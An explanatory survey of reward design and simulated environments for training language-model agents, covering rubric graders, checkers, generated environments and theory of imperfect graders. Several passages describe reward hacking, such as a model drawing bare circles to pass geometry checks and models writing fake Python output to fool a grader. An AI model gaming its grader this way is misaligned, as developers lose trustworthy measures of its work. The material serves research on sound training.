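GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also did the grading, so if it misunderstands a clause, the test may not reveal it. According to OpenAI, models fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the opposite and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right response in training for the wrong reason and then behave differently elsewhere.

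### A specification built from the prompt alone

A company can afford to check 596 rubrics by hand, but training may need many thousands. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, generate a grader for each prompt automatically, for tasks such as writing and giving advice. Before training, they build a specification for each prompt $x$:

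$$S(x) = \{\mathcal{R}_x, \mathcal{C}_x\}$$

$\mathcal{R}_x$ is a rubric and $\mathcal{C}_x$ is a set of executable checkers, short programs that test explicit requirements. Both come from the prompt alone, without a reference answer, human preferences or sample responses. The same criteria apply to every response to the prompt.

To make the rubric, a small model labels the prompt with a task type, and GPT-5 writes weighted criteria from a template for that type. Each criterion should cover one thing, overlap little with the others and separate good responses from better ones. To make the checkers, another model extracts requirements of fixed types from the prompt, such as word counts, required phrases and opening words, and turns each into Python code. About 5,000 instruction-following prompts yielded 8,887 such requirements. The pipeline runs each checker once and, if the code crashes,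 requests a new version up to three times. This test doesn't detect code that runs but measures the wrong thing.

The specification also cannot include what the user left out. Ana did not say whether other meetings may be moved, so GPT-5 would have to guess, and training would apply that guess to every attempt.

During training, each response receives three scores between 0 and 1. A judge marks every rubric criterion separately, which gives the weighted average $s_r$ from the formula above. The share of checkers that the response passes is $s_c$. The judge also rates the response as a whole from 0 to 10, and a tenth of that rating is the global score $s_g$. The reward for a prompt with at least one checker is

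$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

and for a prompt without any it is $(s_r + \alpha s_g)/(1+\alpha)$. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to 0 over 800 training steps.

Suppose a user asks for a notice of at most 100 words that mentions the warranty. A lively response of 130 words scores 0.9 on the rubric, 0.9 overall and 0.5 on the checkers. A dull response that meets both requirements scores 0.6, 0.6 and 1 on the same measures. At the start of this schedule, the lively response has the higher combined reward, 0.77 to 0.73. By the end, the dull one leads by 0.80 to 0.70, with the order switching about a third of the way through. Early in training, the reward can favour a response that breaks an explicit requirement, because the checker scores are averaged with the others and failing a check doesn't disqualify a response.

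Weng and colleagues first tested how well the reward ranked existing responses. On RewardBench 2, a collection of such comparisons, their judge scored 80.0 when it rated each response as a whole and 77.0 when it used only the rubric. Combining the two raised the score to 84.7, and adding the checkers raised it to 85.1, slightly above the 84.1 of a reward model trained on preference data. On a second benchmark, the trained reward model scored higher, 92.8 to 91.1. A rubric therefore does not always improve on an overall rating, and much of the benefit came from combining them. This makes the schedule for $\alpha$ questionable, because for prompts without checkers it leaves the rubric as the only signal at the end of training. The team did not test other schedules.

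The checkers matter more where a prompt contains explicit requirements. The team took 100 such prompts with 16 responses each and scored every response ten times. The top-ranked response met all the checkable requirements in 69.5% of cases with the checkers and 48.0% without them. This measures agreement with the checkers, so it can't show whether a checker tests the wrong thing. The checkers also made the scores more stable, reducing how often a response's advantage changed sign between repeated scorings from 18.6% to 11.8% of cases. Chance therefore still sometimes decides whether training encourages or discourages a response.

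Four models trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with this reward improved by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks. GPT-4.1 scored three of the five, so part of the gain consists of one language model's high scores for what another had rewarded. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better with all three signals than with the rubric alone. Using a judge during training lengthened each step from 313 to 449 seconds, even when the judge ran in parallel with the model.

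Automated graders also fail for reasons unrelated to the attempt. When a checker keeps crashing during training, the pipeline counts the requirement as unmet. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes a similar problem in a project that trained a model to write programs that produce paintings. Paintings that took too long to render, or whose scorer did not respond, received a zero, the same as a bad painting. These failures affected about 1.5% of all attempts and 5.2% of those in the worst run. The project's engineer later excluded them from the comparison within each group.

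### A score that rose without a bird

A drawing task shows that a hybrid grader can fail even if each of its parts works. In Hugging Face's *Pelican SVG Environment*, built on the OpenEnv framework, a model writes code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle and never sees the result. The grader has three layers. A gate rejects files that don't display properly or that cheat, for example by including a ready-made image. Seven geometric checks, with a weight of 0.35, look for two similar wheels at the same height, something that joins them, and a rider of plausible size. A vision model provides the remaining 0.65. It first describes the picture without knowing the task, then answers yes-or-no questions about its features. The blind description guards against leading questions. The vision model said yes when asked whether one picture showed a pelican riding a bicycle, but called it a cartoon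 duck when asked only to describe it.

Hugging Face twice trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the geometric checks alone. On new drawings, the average geometry score rose from 0.374 to 0.619 in one run and 0.643 in the other. The vision model's score stayed close to zero, at 0.0075 and 0.0139. In one run's test drawings, the word "bird" appeared in one blind description before training and in none afterwards. The geometric checks didn't require a recognisable bird. Two equal circles, a bar between them and a blob on top were enough for full marks, and the model learned to draw just that.

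Adding the vision model to the reward did not help. After a further run with all three layers, the geometry score was 0.321, no better than before training. The vision model gave nearly every drawing zero, so its score rarely distinguished between attempts in a group, while the weight on geometry fell from 1 to 0.35. The same vision model gave a non-zero score to 138 of 139 drawings by leading models. How well a grader works for training therefore depends on the model being trained as well as the task, and Hugging Face advises developers to measure how often the grader's score is above zero before starting training.

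The grader also rejected good work. It misidentified a large rider as a wheel, and it missed wheels that the code defined once and used twice. Neither fault was apparent from the average scores, and someone found them by looking at the low-scoring drawings. The score also depended on which vision model was the judge, as two models gave the same drawing 0.639 and 0.875.

### Grading taste

Taste in web design seems hard to grade, since a good-looking page has no reference solution and designers disagree. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of it a grader can capture. Their reward has gates for pages that fail to build or display, and four graded parts: tests of the page's functions, measurements of the displayed page such as text contrast and spacing, rubric items scored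 by two judges, and a tournament among the eight attempts in a group. A panel of three to five senior designers also chooses between pairs of pages. These choices help decide which measurements and rubric items can be used in the reward, but are not part of the reward themselves.

To enter the reward, a measurement or rubric item must agree with the designers on at least 85% of the pairs. Its score must drop when someone damages the relevant feature of a page and recover after the repair, in at least 90% of cases. It may score a page built to trick it above one that designers like in no more than 20% of cases, and it must give stable results. Seven of 16 measurements passed, including contrast, spacing, type sizes and accessibility. Alignment, colour choice and line length were among those that failed. Six of ten rubric dimensions passed, with text quality and craftsmanship among the failures.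 The team had calculated that a precise estimate of agreement needs about 385 pairs per dimension, but it had only 240 in all, so some of the close decisions could have gone the other way.

One attempt at building a page from a brief shows how the parts combine. It passed all gates and scored 0.93 for functions, 0.89 for measurements, 0.76 for the rubric and 0.67 in the tournament. The weights were 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the grader deducted 0.02 for excess length and extra turns:

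$$R = 1 \times (0.093 + 0.267 + 0.228 + 0.201 - 0.020) \approx 0.77$$

Choubey and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to edit a page over up to 20 turns, using a text description of how the page displays. Training raised an index of design quality from 0.598 to 0.700 on kinds of task the model had not trained on. The index overlaps with the reward, so designers' judgements are better evidence. In 400 blind comparisons, designers preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's 60% of the time (95% interval 55% to 65%). Against the original model with an automatically improved prompt, the trained model won 55% of 200 comparisons, which is too few to rule out chance. When the model had to write a page in one go, without revising, only 35% of the improvement in the index remained.

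A grader can thus score some aspects of taste well enough for experts to notice the difference after training. The part that passed consists mostly of rules that designers agree on, and it largely leaves out composition. The study also missed one of its seven targets, distinctiveness, which fell from 0.47 to 0.454 as the trained model's pages became slightly more alike. The team had measures of how far a page departs from generic designs, but these could not pass the test of agreement with designers because an unusual page is not necessarily better. In tasks that called for a particular artistic direction, 80% of the reward came from judges, which favoured middle-of-the-road designs.

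The watercolour project had the same difficulty with a more personal standard. An engineer at Hugging Face rated computer-generated flower paintings and kept 178 as a pool of examples. In the main run, 60% of the reward depended on how often a judge preferred a new painting to paintings from this pool, and 30% came from a model of general human preferences. The average reward rose from 0.45 in the first third of the run to 0.72 in the last, largely because very poor paintings became rare. No independent panel judged the results. The instruction asked for 15 to 30 painted shapes, but the reward didn't measure this, and the model used between 7 and 9. The paintings also became more similar within each run. All the examples in the pool showed the same kind of flower, and more varied paintings would require a more varied pool.

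## How simulated environments are built

The environment limits both what a grader can score and what an agent can practise. If Ana's simulated calendar doesn't support invitations, a grader can't check whether Ben accepted one, and the agent can't learn from training there to wait for his reply.

### What the author has to specify

Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research paper on agents that operate web applications, define an environment by five elements:

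$$E = (S, A, T, O, D_0)$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the actions, $T$ the rules by which actions change the state, $O$ the rules for what the agent sees, and $D_0$ the starting database.

In Ana's task, the state consists of all the entries on the three calendars, and the actions are calls to the calendar tools. The transition rules determine what happens if the agent books a slot that is already taken. The grader needs its check for overlaps only if the calendar program allows double bookings. If the program refuses them, the agent gets an error message it can learn from. The observation rules determine what the agent can see. If Chloe's calendar shows only "busy" on Tuesday morning, the agent cannot know that the entry is a doctor's appointment.

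Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* and use the standard mathematical model for such situations, the partially observable Markov decision process. The agent never sees the full state, so it chooses each action based on what it has seen and done so far. The transition rules give the probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In a calendar database, nearly all of these probabilities are 0 or 1, but a simulated person may respond to the same question in several ways.

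The author also has to define how an attempt starts and ends. A reset restores $D_0$, so that every attempt in a group faces the same situation and a difference in score reflects what the agent did. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,024 attempts at a time, each with its own copy of the database. An attempt ends when the agent declares it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. If the limit is tight, an agent can fail because it works slowly, even when its work is sound. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 20 steps, it ran out of steps on 13.7% of the tasks.

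### Four common forms

| Form | State | Actions | Reset | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository in a container | Files and installed software | Run commands, edit files | Start a fresh container | Colleagues, and the other systems the code works with |
| Clone of a web application | The application's database | Click, type, scroll | Restore the database | Features and rules that nobody rebuilt |
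| Tool servers over a database | The database | Call named functions | Restore the database | The screen, and often untidy data |
| Simulated user | A written brief and the conversation so far | Send messages | Start a new conversation | The moods and inconsistencies of real people |

A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that each copy behaves the same way. The SWE-Gym coding tasks run in containers. This kind of environment requires the least invention, because the software already exists and whoever builds the environment only has to get the right past version running.

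Live websites make poor training environments, so developers build copies. According to Pandya and colleagues, live sites cannot be returned to an earlier state, they block or slow down automated visitors, and an agent's mistakes would affect real accounts. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent rebuild 149 websites from screenshots, for under four dollars each. The coding agent wrote each site, its database and a programming library that graders can use to query the data, then tested the copy in a browser and fixed what failed. Four graduate students who checked a sample rated the appearance 4.7 out of 5. They found that navigation and forms always worked, but filters worked in only 88% of cases and search in 81%. A copy can therefore look more faithful than it is, and screenshots show little about rules such as who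 may cancel a booking.

Tool servers have no screen. The agent calls functions such as "create event", often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing tools to a model. Usually a program executes the call, but some developers avoid this programming by having a language model make up the response. Wang and colleagues object that the model may contradict its earlier responses about the environment's state, and that every step requires another model call.

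A simulated user is a language model that plays the person who made the request. Noronha and colleagues note that the benchmarks τ-bench and τ²-bench combine simulated users with tools and company rules. τ²-bench covers conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. In Ana's task, the agent currently has no way to ask whether other meetings may move, but a simulated Ana could tell it. The task's author would have to write down what Ana knows, what she wants and what she mentions only if asked. Her replies would also vary between attempts, so an attempt could score higher because Ana happened to share more information. Many generated environments avoid these difficulties by leaving the user out. Wang and colleagues require each task to contain every detail the agent needs, so an agent trained only on those tasks never has a reason to ask a question.

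### Agent World Model: tasks first

Building such environments by hand is slow, and several teams now generate them. Agent World Model, which Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, uses GPT-5 for every stage:

1. **Scenarios.** Starting from 100 well-known website names, GPT-5 proposes further applications, such as an online shop. Filters keep those in which users create and change records, remove near-duplicates and limit the most common categories. This leaves 1,000.
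2. **Tasks.** GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario. The agent must be able to do them with tool calls alone, and the user counts as already logged in.
3. **Database.** GPT-5 works out which tables the ten tasks require and defines those.
4. **Sample data.** It adds the records that each task presupposes. A task about updating a product's stock, for example, needs a product with some stock.
5. **Tools.** It first lists the functions with their inputs and outputs, then writes the code. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
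6. **Grading.** For each task it writes a program that compares the database before and after the attempt. GPT-5 reads the program's findings together with the record of the attempt and gives the verdict.

The pipeline runs the database, data and tool code as soon as GPT-5 has written it. If the code fails, GPT-5 gets a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. To save money, the team tolerated failures in up to 10% of the tables and records.

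Environments whose code runs can still contain bugs. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 100 of the environments and reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. They considered 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete. These are models' opinions and may be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues trained three models, each of which never solved between 24% and 28% of its tasks. If the reviewers' estimates hold for the training tasks, about half of those unsolved tasks could be impossible, rather than hard as Wang and colleagues suggest.

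### AutoGym: the solution path first

Noronha and colleagues at Amazon based their first prototype of AutoGym on Agent World Model, which writes the task first. They argue that this order does not guarantee that the environment will contain an answer that an agent can find and a grader can check. AutoGym (September 2026) therefore starts with the route to the answer and writes the task afterwards.

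In one AutoGym example, a school psychologist suspects an error in a colleague's summary of overdue student evaluations. AutoGym first generates the workplace and the person, and sets the task's difficulty and vagueness. It then writes the solution path, which is to take this cycle's figures for the elementary schools from the official sheet, find the required completion rate in the policy document, and list the schools below that rate with their shortfalls.

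The distractors, which are pieces of misleading material, come next. The environment will contain a second sheet that gives one school 88.0% instead of 72.7%, rows from an earlier cycle, an outdated policy clause that requires 90%, and a slide deck with an 80% target that the district never adopted. AutoGym writes the question only after this step, in the voice of a busy professional who doesn't mention the threshold. It lists every value the question omits and checks that the agent will be able to find each one with its tools.

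AutoGym now creates the data, in this case five tables with 165 rows, of which 15 matter. The solution path leads to five schools that miss the required 85% by between 0.4 and 12.3 percentage points. An agent that relied on the slide deck's 80% would report only two. Finally, AutoGym checks for distractors that block the path and for other answers that would be equally defensible. If it finds a fault, it repairs the part responsible and rebuilds the environment.

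This order ensures that an answer exists and that the agent can reach it, but it offers less protection against a mistaken path. If the generator misjudges which sheet a psychologist would trust, the data, answer and grader will be consistent but wrong. The team had people inspect every task in its office collection for such problems. A language model that reviewed the same collection gave its lowest mark, 78 out of 100, to the realism of the tools, partly because each task had its own database. It also flagged some distractors as unnaturally placed.

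### Echoverse: workflows first

Pandya and colleagues start from the workflows that an agent should learn, such as booking a flat or disputing a payment. They call a simulated application deep if it supports every step of each workflow its tasks require. By this standard, a booking site with many pages is still shallow if users can't set the number of guests.

The Echoverse pipeline expands a few handwritten scenarios into a specification and then into claims that a machine can check, such as "cancelling a meeting removes it from both participants' calendars". Coding agents write the database, the server and the web pages. Other agents operate the pages, read the database and report which claims fail, and the application moves to the next stage only when at least 95% of the claims hold. The pipeline then writes tasks about people and items that exist in the database. An agent checks that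 each task is possible by reading the source code and trying the interface. The team didn't use a model's success as the test of possibility because that would have favoured tasks that suit that model.

Ten of Microsoft's twelve applications imitate products such as mail, banking and health records. The other two each repeat a single control that agents find difficult. One presents date pickers in 100 different web interfaces, and the other presents nested search filters in 200. The lodging site uses real Airbnb listings and the forum uses real comments, while the mail, banking and health data are synthetic.

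| Pipeline | What comes first | Reported scale | Data behind a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | Tasks | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | 129 records on average, which ten tasks share |
| AutoGym | Solution path | 600 tasks in six fields in under ten hours; 86% survived repair | A separate database for each task |
| Echoverse | Workflows | 12 applications | 1,800 to 4 million rows in the ten product imitations |
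| Chae and colleagues | Screenshots of real sites | 149 websites, 7,400 tasks | A rebuilt site, which about 50 tasks share |

The number of environments is not very informative by itself, because one Echoverse forum holds far more data than all 1,000 of Wang and colleagues' databases combined. Pandya and colleagues argue that the depth of environments affects what a model learns more than their number does, though their direct comparison covers only two websites.

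### What shared interfaces standardise

Environments from different authors used to need separate code to connect them to each training program. OpenEnv, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes on its blog, reduces the connection to three operations. `reset` starts an attempt, `step` submits an action and returns what the agent sees, the reward and whether the attempt is over, and `state` reports the current state. A training program that can run the word game Wordle through these operations can also run a calendar environment. Some OpenEnv environments also describe their tools through MCP so agents outside the training run can use them.

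NVIDIA offers a similar framework, NeMo Gym, which it used to train Nemotron 3 Super on 37 datasets with 21 graders and about 1.2 million attempts. NeMo Gym divides the work among agent, resources and model servers. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Components*, the agent server runs each attempt by calling the model, passing tool calls to the resources server and collecting the reward. The model server provides one interface to different language models. A developer can therefore change the model while keeping the tools and tasks, or test the same model with a different harness.

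With either framework, the author still defines the task by choosing which actions are valid, what the agent sees, when the work is complete and how to score it. A shared interface also doesn't guarantee that the software behind it works. Every OpenEnv environment has a `reset` operation, but that operation may fail to clear all the data.

### How faulty software changes the lesson

When a training environment has a bug, the model adapts to it. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W lists the faults she has seen most often in years of reading models' attempts, including during her work on Google's Gemini models. The calendar examples below are invented.

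| Fault | In Ana's calendar | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A calendar still shows its old entries after a booking | Checking the result leads to failure |
| Incomplete reset | The last attempt's budget meeting is still there | Nothing reliable, since the score depends on an earlier attempt |
| Silent timeout | The tool reports success although the server never responded | Calls always work, so there is no need to retry |
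| Action absent from the real product | The agent can accept invitations on Ben's behalf | A shortcut that will be missing in use |
| Data cleaner than real data | Every entry has a title and the right time zone | No way of handling entries that lack them |

As an example of stale data, Auriel W describes a sales agent whose simulated customer database returns records that are minutes out of date when the database is busy. The agent makes sensible decisions from wrong information, gets a low score, and learns to send routine emails instead of moving deals forward. She only outlines the case.

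The same fault could cause this in Ana's task. The agent reads the three calendars, finds Wednesday at 14:00 free and creates "Budget review". It then reads Chloe's calendar again to check that the booking worked. The server returns a copy it saved before the booking, so the meeting seems to be missing. The agent concludes that its call failed and creates the event again. Chloe's calendar now has two meetings at the same hour, so the overlap check fails and the attempt scores 0.

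Suppose all eight attempts in a group find the right slot. Five stop after booking and score 1, while three check their work and score 0. The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so GRPO gives each of the five an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three −1.29. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to check its bookings, which raises the average score. A developer who looks only at that average will think the run is going well.

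Auriel W's list is a practitioner's account without frequencies, but other teams have measured a few of these problems. When Chae and colleagues had people review about 30 tasks on their rebuilt websites, the grader was right in 76% of cases. The most common cause of error was a reset that filled the site with random data that didn't match the data the grader checked against. In Echoverse's lodging application, agents could not operate the control for the number of guests. It kept its default value without warning, so every booking for a different number failed. Repairing the control raised the share of those bookings that could succeed from 48% to 78%. Pandya and colleagues point out that human testers easily miss such a fault because a person sets the number of guests without thinking.

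Auriel W advises developers to fix the harness before anything else if more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment. Wang and colleagues report a rate of about 4% during training, just below her limit. Such a rate includes only detected faults, and a stale calendar or a false report of success is easy to miss because it looks like a normal response.

Developers must also decide how to handle the failures they detect. Wang and colleagues end an attempt at the first server error and give it 0, the same score as a wrong attempt. Because the attempt ends there, the agent never practises trying again. If other attempts in the group succeed, the 0 also makes training discourage whatever the agent did before the server failed. Excluding such attempts from the group, as the engineer of the watercolour project did, avoids this misleading penalty.

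## What theory says about training on an imperfect specification

Bugs in an environment and gaps in a grader both give the model wrong scores. How much these scores harm training depends on whether the errors are random or always favour the same answers. Even a grader that applies its rules correctly can reward the wrong behaviour if the rules leave out something the developer cares about.

### Random grader errors

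Suppose a model succeeds at a task in a share $p$ of its attempts. The grader accepts a wrong attempt with probability $a$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, the false-negative rate. Each error is a fresh draw that depends only on whether the attempt was right. The expected score is then

$$E[r] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

Suppose a grader passes a wrong attempt with probability $a = 0.1$ and fails a right one with probability $b = 0.3$. A model that is right 20% of the time then scores 0.22 on average. If it improves to 50%, its score rises to 0.40. That gain of 0.18 is smaller than the true gain of 0.30, but a better model still scores higher as long as $a + b$ is below 1. If $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.6, the average score is 0.4 no matter how often the model is right. When $a + b$ is above 1, wrong attempts score higher on average than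 right ones, and training makes the model worse.

Statisticians call the factor $1-a-b$ Youden's index, or $J$. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated that under GRPO, the average advantage of right attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, at 20% success, the gap is about 1.45, compared with 2.5 for a perfect grader. They describe training as a continuous flow of probability between right and wrong attempts. For any positive $J$, the flow ends with the model always right, so random error affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. When they randomly corrupted the scores of Python programming tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model improved with positive $J$ and got worse with negative $J$.

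Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as with a faultless grader, but the delay grows as the model improves. In the example, their equation implies that a model starting at 20% success needs about 1.6 times as much training to reach 50%, about 4 times as much to reach 99%, and about 12 times as much to reach 99.9%. Near the end, almost all attempts are correct and the grader still rejects 30% of them, so the few real mistakes hardly stand out among the rejections. A run with a fixed budget may therefore stop well short of the accuracy it would have reached with more training.

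### When the same wrong answer always passes

Many grader errors repeat. Ana's four checks, for example, accept the deletion of Chloe's appointment every time. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that such errors don't average out over training.

A short derivation shows where it leads. Clay and colleagues write the usual training objective as the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. For a single task, with $\pi_0(y)$ as the probability of answer $y$ before training and $\pi(y)$ as its probability afterwards, training should maximise

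$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ has the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rad and colleagues obtain the same form for a single penalised update. For any two accepted answers $y$ and $y'$, the reward is 1 in both cases, so the exponential and $Z$ cancel:

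$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}$$

Training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. If 5% of attempts were right at the start, 1% were wrong but always accepted, and 94% were wrong and rejected, right answers would remain five times as common as accepted wrong ones.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Right | Wrong but accepted | Measured score |
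|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 26.7% | 5.3% | 32.0% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 15.1% | 90.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 99.9% |
| Limit as $\beta$ approaches 0 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% |

In the limit, one answer in six is wrong ($0.01/0.06$) and the measured score is perfect. Testing the grader before training would have given little warning. The grader accepts about 1.1% of the starting model's wrong attempts and rejects no right ones, so $J$ is 0.99. By the end, training has removed the wrong answers that the grader can catch and the grader accepts all the others, so $J$ has fallen to 0.

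Persistent false negatives usually do less damage. If the grader always rejects Thursday, the model learns to book Wednesday, which is also right. The harm is greater when the grader rejects every right answer to a task, because the model then has nothing to learn from.

The penalty also changes the result for random error. With it, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$, a model that starts at 20% correct levels off at 97.4% with a perfect grader and at 83.4% with the error rates of the first example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, makes the same qualification.

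Without any penalty, accepted answers do not keep their relative odds. Rad and colleagues find that the correct method most common at the start eventually displaces all the other correct ones. A wrong answer that always passes gets the same scores as a right one, so it should displace other answers or be displaced in the same way. If the wrong answer starts at 1% of attempts and all the right attempts use one method that starts at 5%, the wrong answer dies out. If the right attempts are instead spread over ten methods at 0.5% each, the wrong answer is the most common accepted one and displaces them. Many implementations leave the penalty out, so the 16.7% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

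### When one trick works on many tasks

The derivation treats each task separately, as if the model had a different set of probabilities for each. Under this assumption, if the grader accepts all right answers, persistent false positives cannot push true success below its starting level, because the probabilities of right answers and accepted wrong answers grow by the same factor while those of rejected answers shrink.

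Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found a case where true success did fall. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a faultless grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then made the grader accept any response that contained a certain word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising too early. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, as the models learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an invented output.

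Several assumptions of the derivation fail here. A model uses the same weights for every task, so a habit that is rewarded on one sum becomes more likely on all of them. The model needs to learn the trick only once, whereas the steps to a right answer differ from sum to sum and are harder to learn. Training also doesn't adjust the probability of each whole answer independently. Rewarding a response for containing "python" also strengthens the style of response in which that word usually appears. Once nearly every response contains the word, all the scores in a group are equal, and training does nothing to restore correct arithmetic.

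Tasks the model cannot yet solve make this worse. Suppose on half of all tasks it never finds the right answer but uses the trick in 1% of attempts. On those tasks, the trick is the only thing the model produces that the grader accepts, so even in the derivation the share of wrong answers approaches 100%. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, the habit can then spread to tasks it had begun to solve.

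Egashira and colleagues relate the outcome to how common the trick is at the start and how closely it goes along with real success. They measure the second with the conditional advantage

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trick $t$ and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a faultless grader would give attempt $y$. Common tricks with a negative value tend to cause collapse, and common tricks with a positive value tend to cause a plateau. Rare tricks with a negative value usually fade away.

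A grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how training will end. One grader in the study accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, and training levelled off. When the team changed it to accept near misses in only one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers but training ended worse, probably because the model learned to systematically overestimate or underestimate. Gupta and Joshi note that no theory yet covers errors of this kind in the way that Rad and colleagues' analysis covers random ones.

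### Objectives that leave something out

The results so far concern graders that misjudge single attempts, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an objective that omits things people value. In their model, a person's utility rises with each attribute of the state of the world, but a constraint, such as limited time or money, prevents the attributes from all increasing forever. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as much as it can.

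If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the robot can reduce any omitted attribute still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The gains from this may outweigh the losses. But the paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level. The first is that, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. In practical terms, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, often because of diminishing returns. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

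Suppose an assistant divides ten hours a week between answering requests ($x$ hours) and checking its work ($y$ hours), and the value to its user is $\ln x + \ln y$. The proxy counts only $x$.

| Hours answering | Hours checking | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Up to five hours, the proxy and the real value rise together, and a developer would have good reason to trust the proxy. Beyond eight hours, the user is worse off than at the start. This harm depends on the two activities competing for the same hours, on a proxy that never changes, and on optimisation that continues without limit. Real training runs stop at some point, so the theorem shows the risk of optimising the proxy too far, but not how close a given run comes to causing harm.

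Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In one, the robot keeps all omitted attributes at their starting values, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. A fifth check in Ana's task, which fails any attempt that changes an existing event, would do this for one attribute, but protecting many attributes that nobody has written down is much harder.

Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot may waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state if the person can tell which attributes matter most and least at each step. For task authors, this supports revising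 a grader during development rather than trying to write a complete one at the start.

### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a stronger guarantee, namely that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and $V(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

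$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi) > V_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

This is a property of a pair of objectives, and it requires only that one such pair of policies exists. Optimisation might never reach those policies.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), although cleaning those two is worth twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it, because the proxy never scores a worse choice above a better one.

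That guarantee fails when the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for settings with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the agent can choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Limiting the choice to policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

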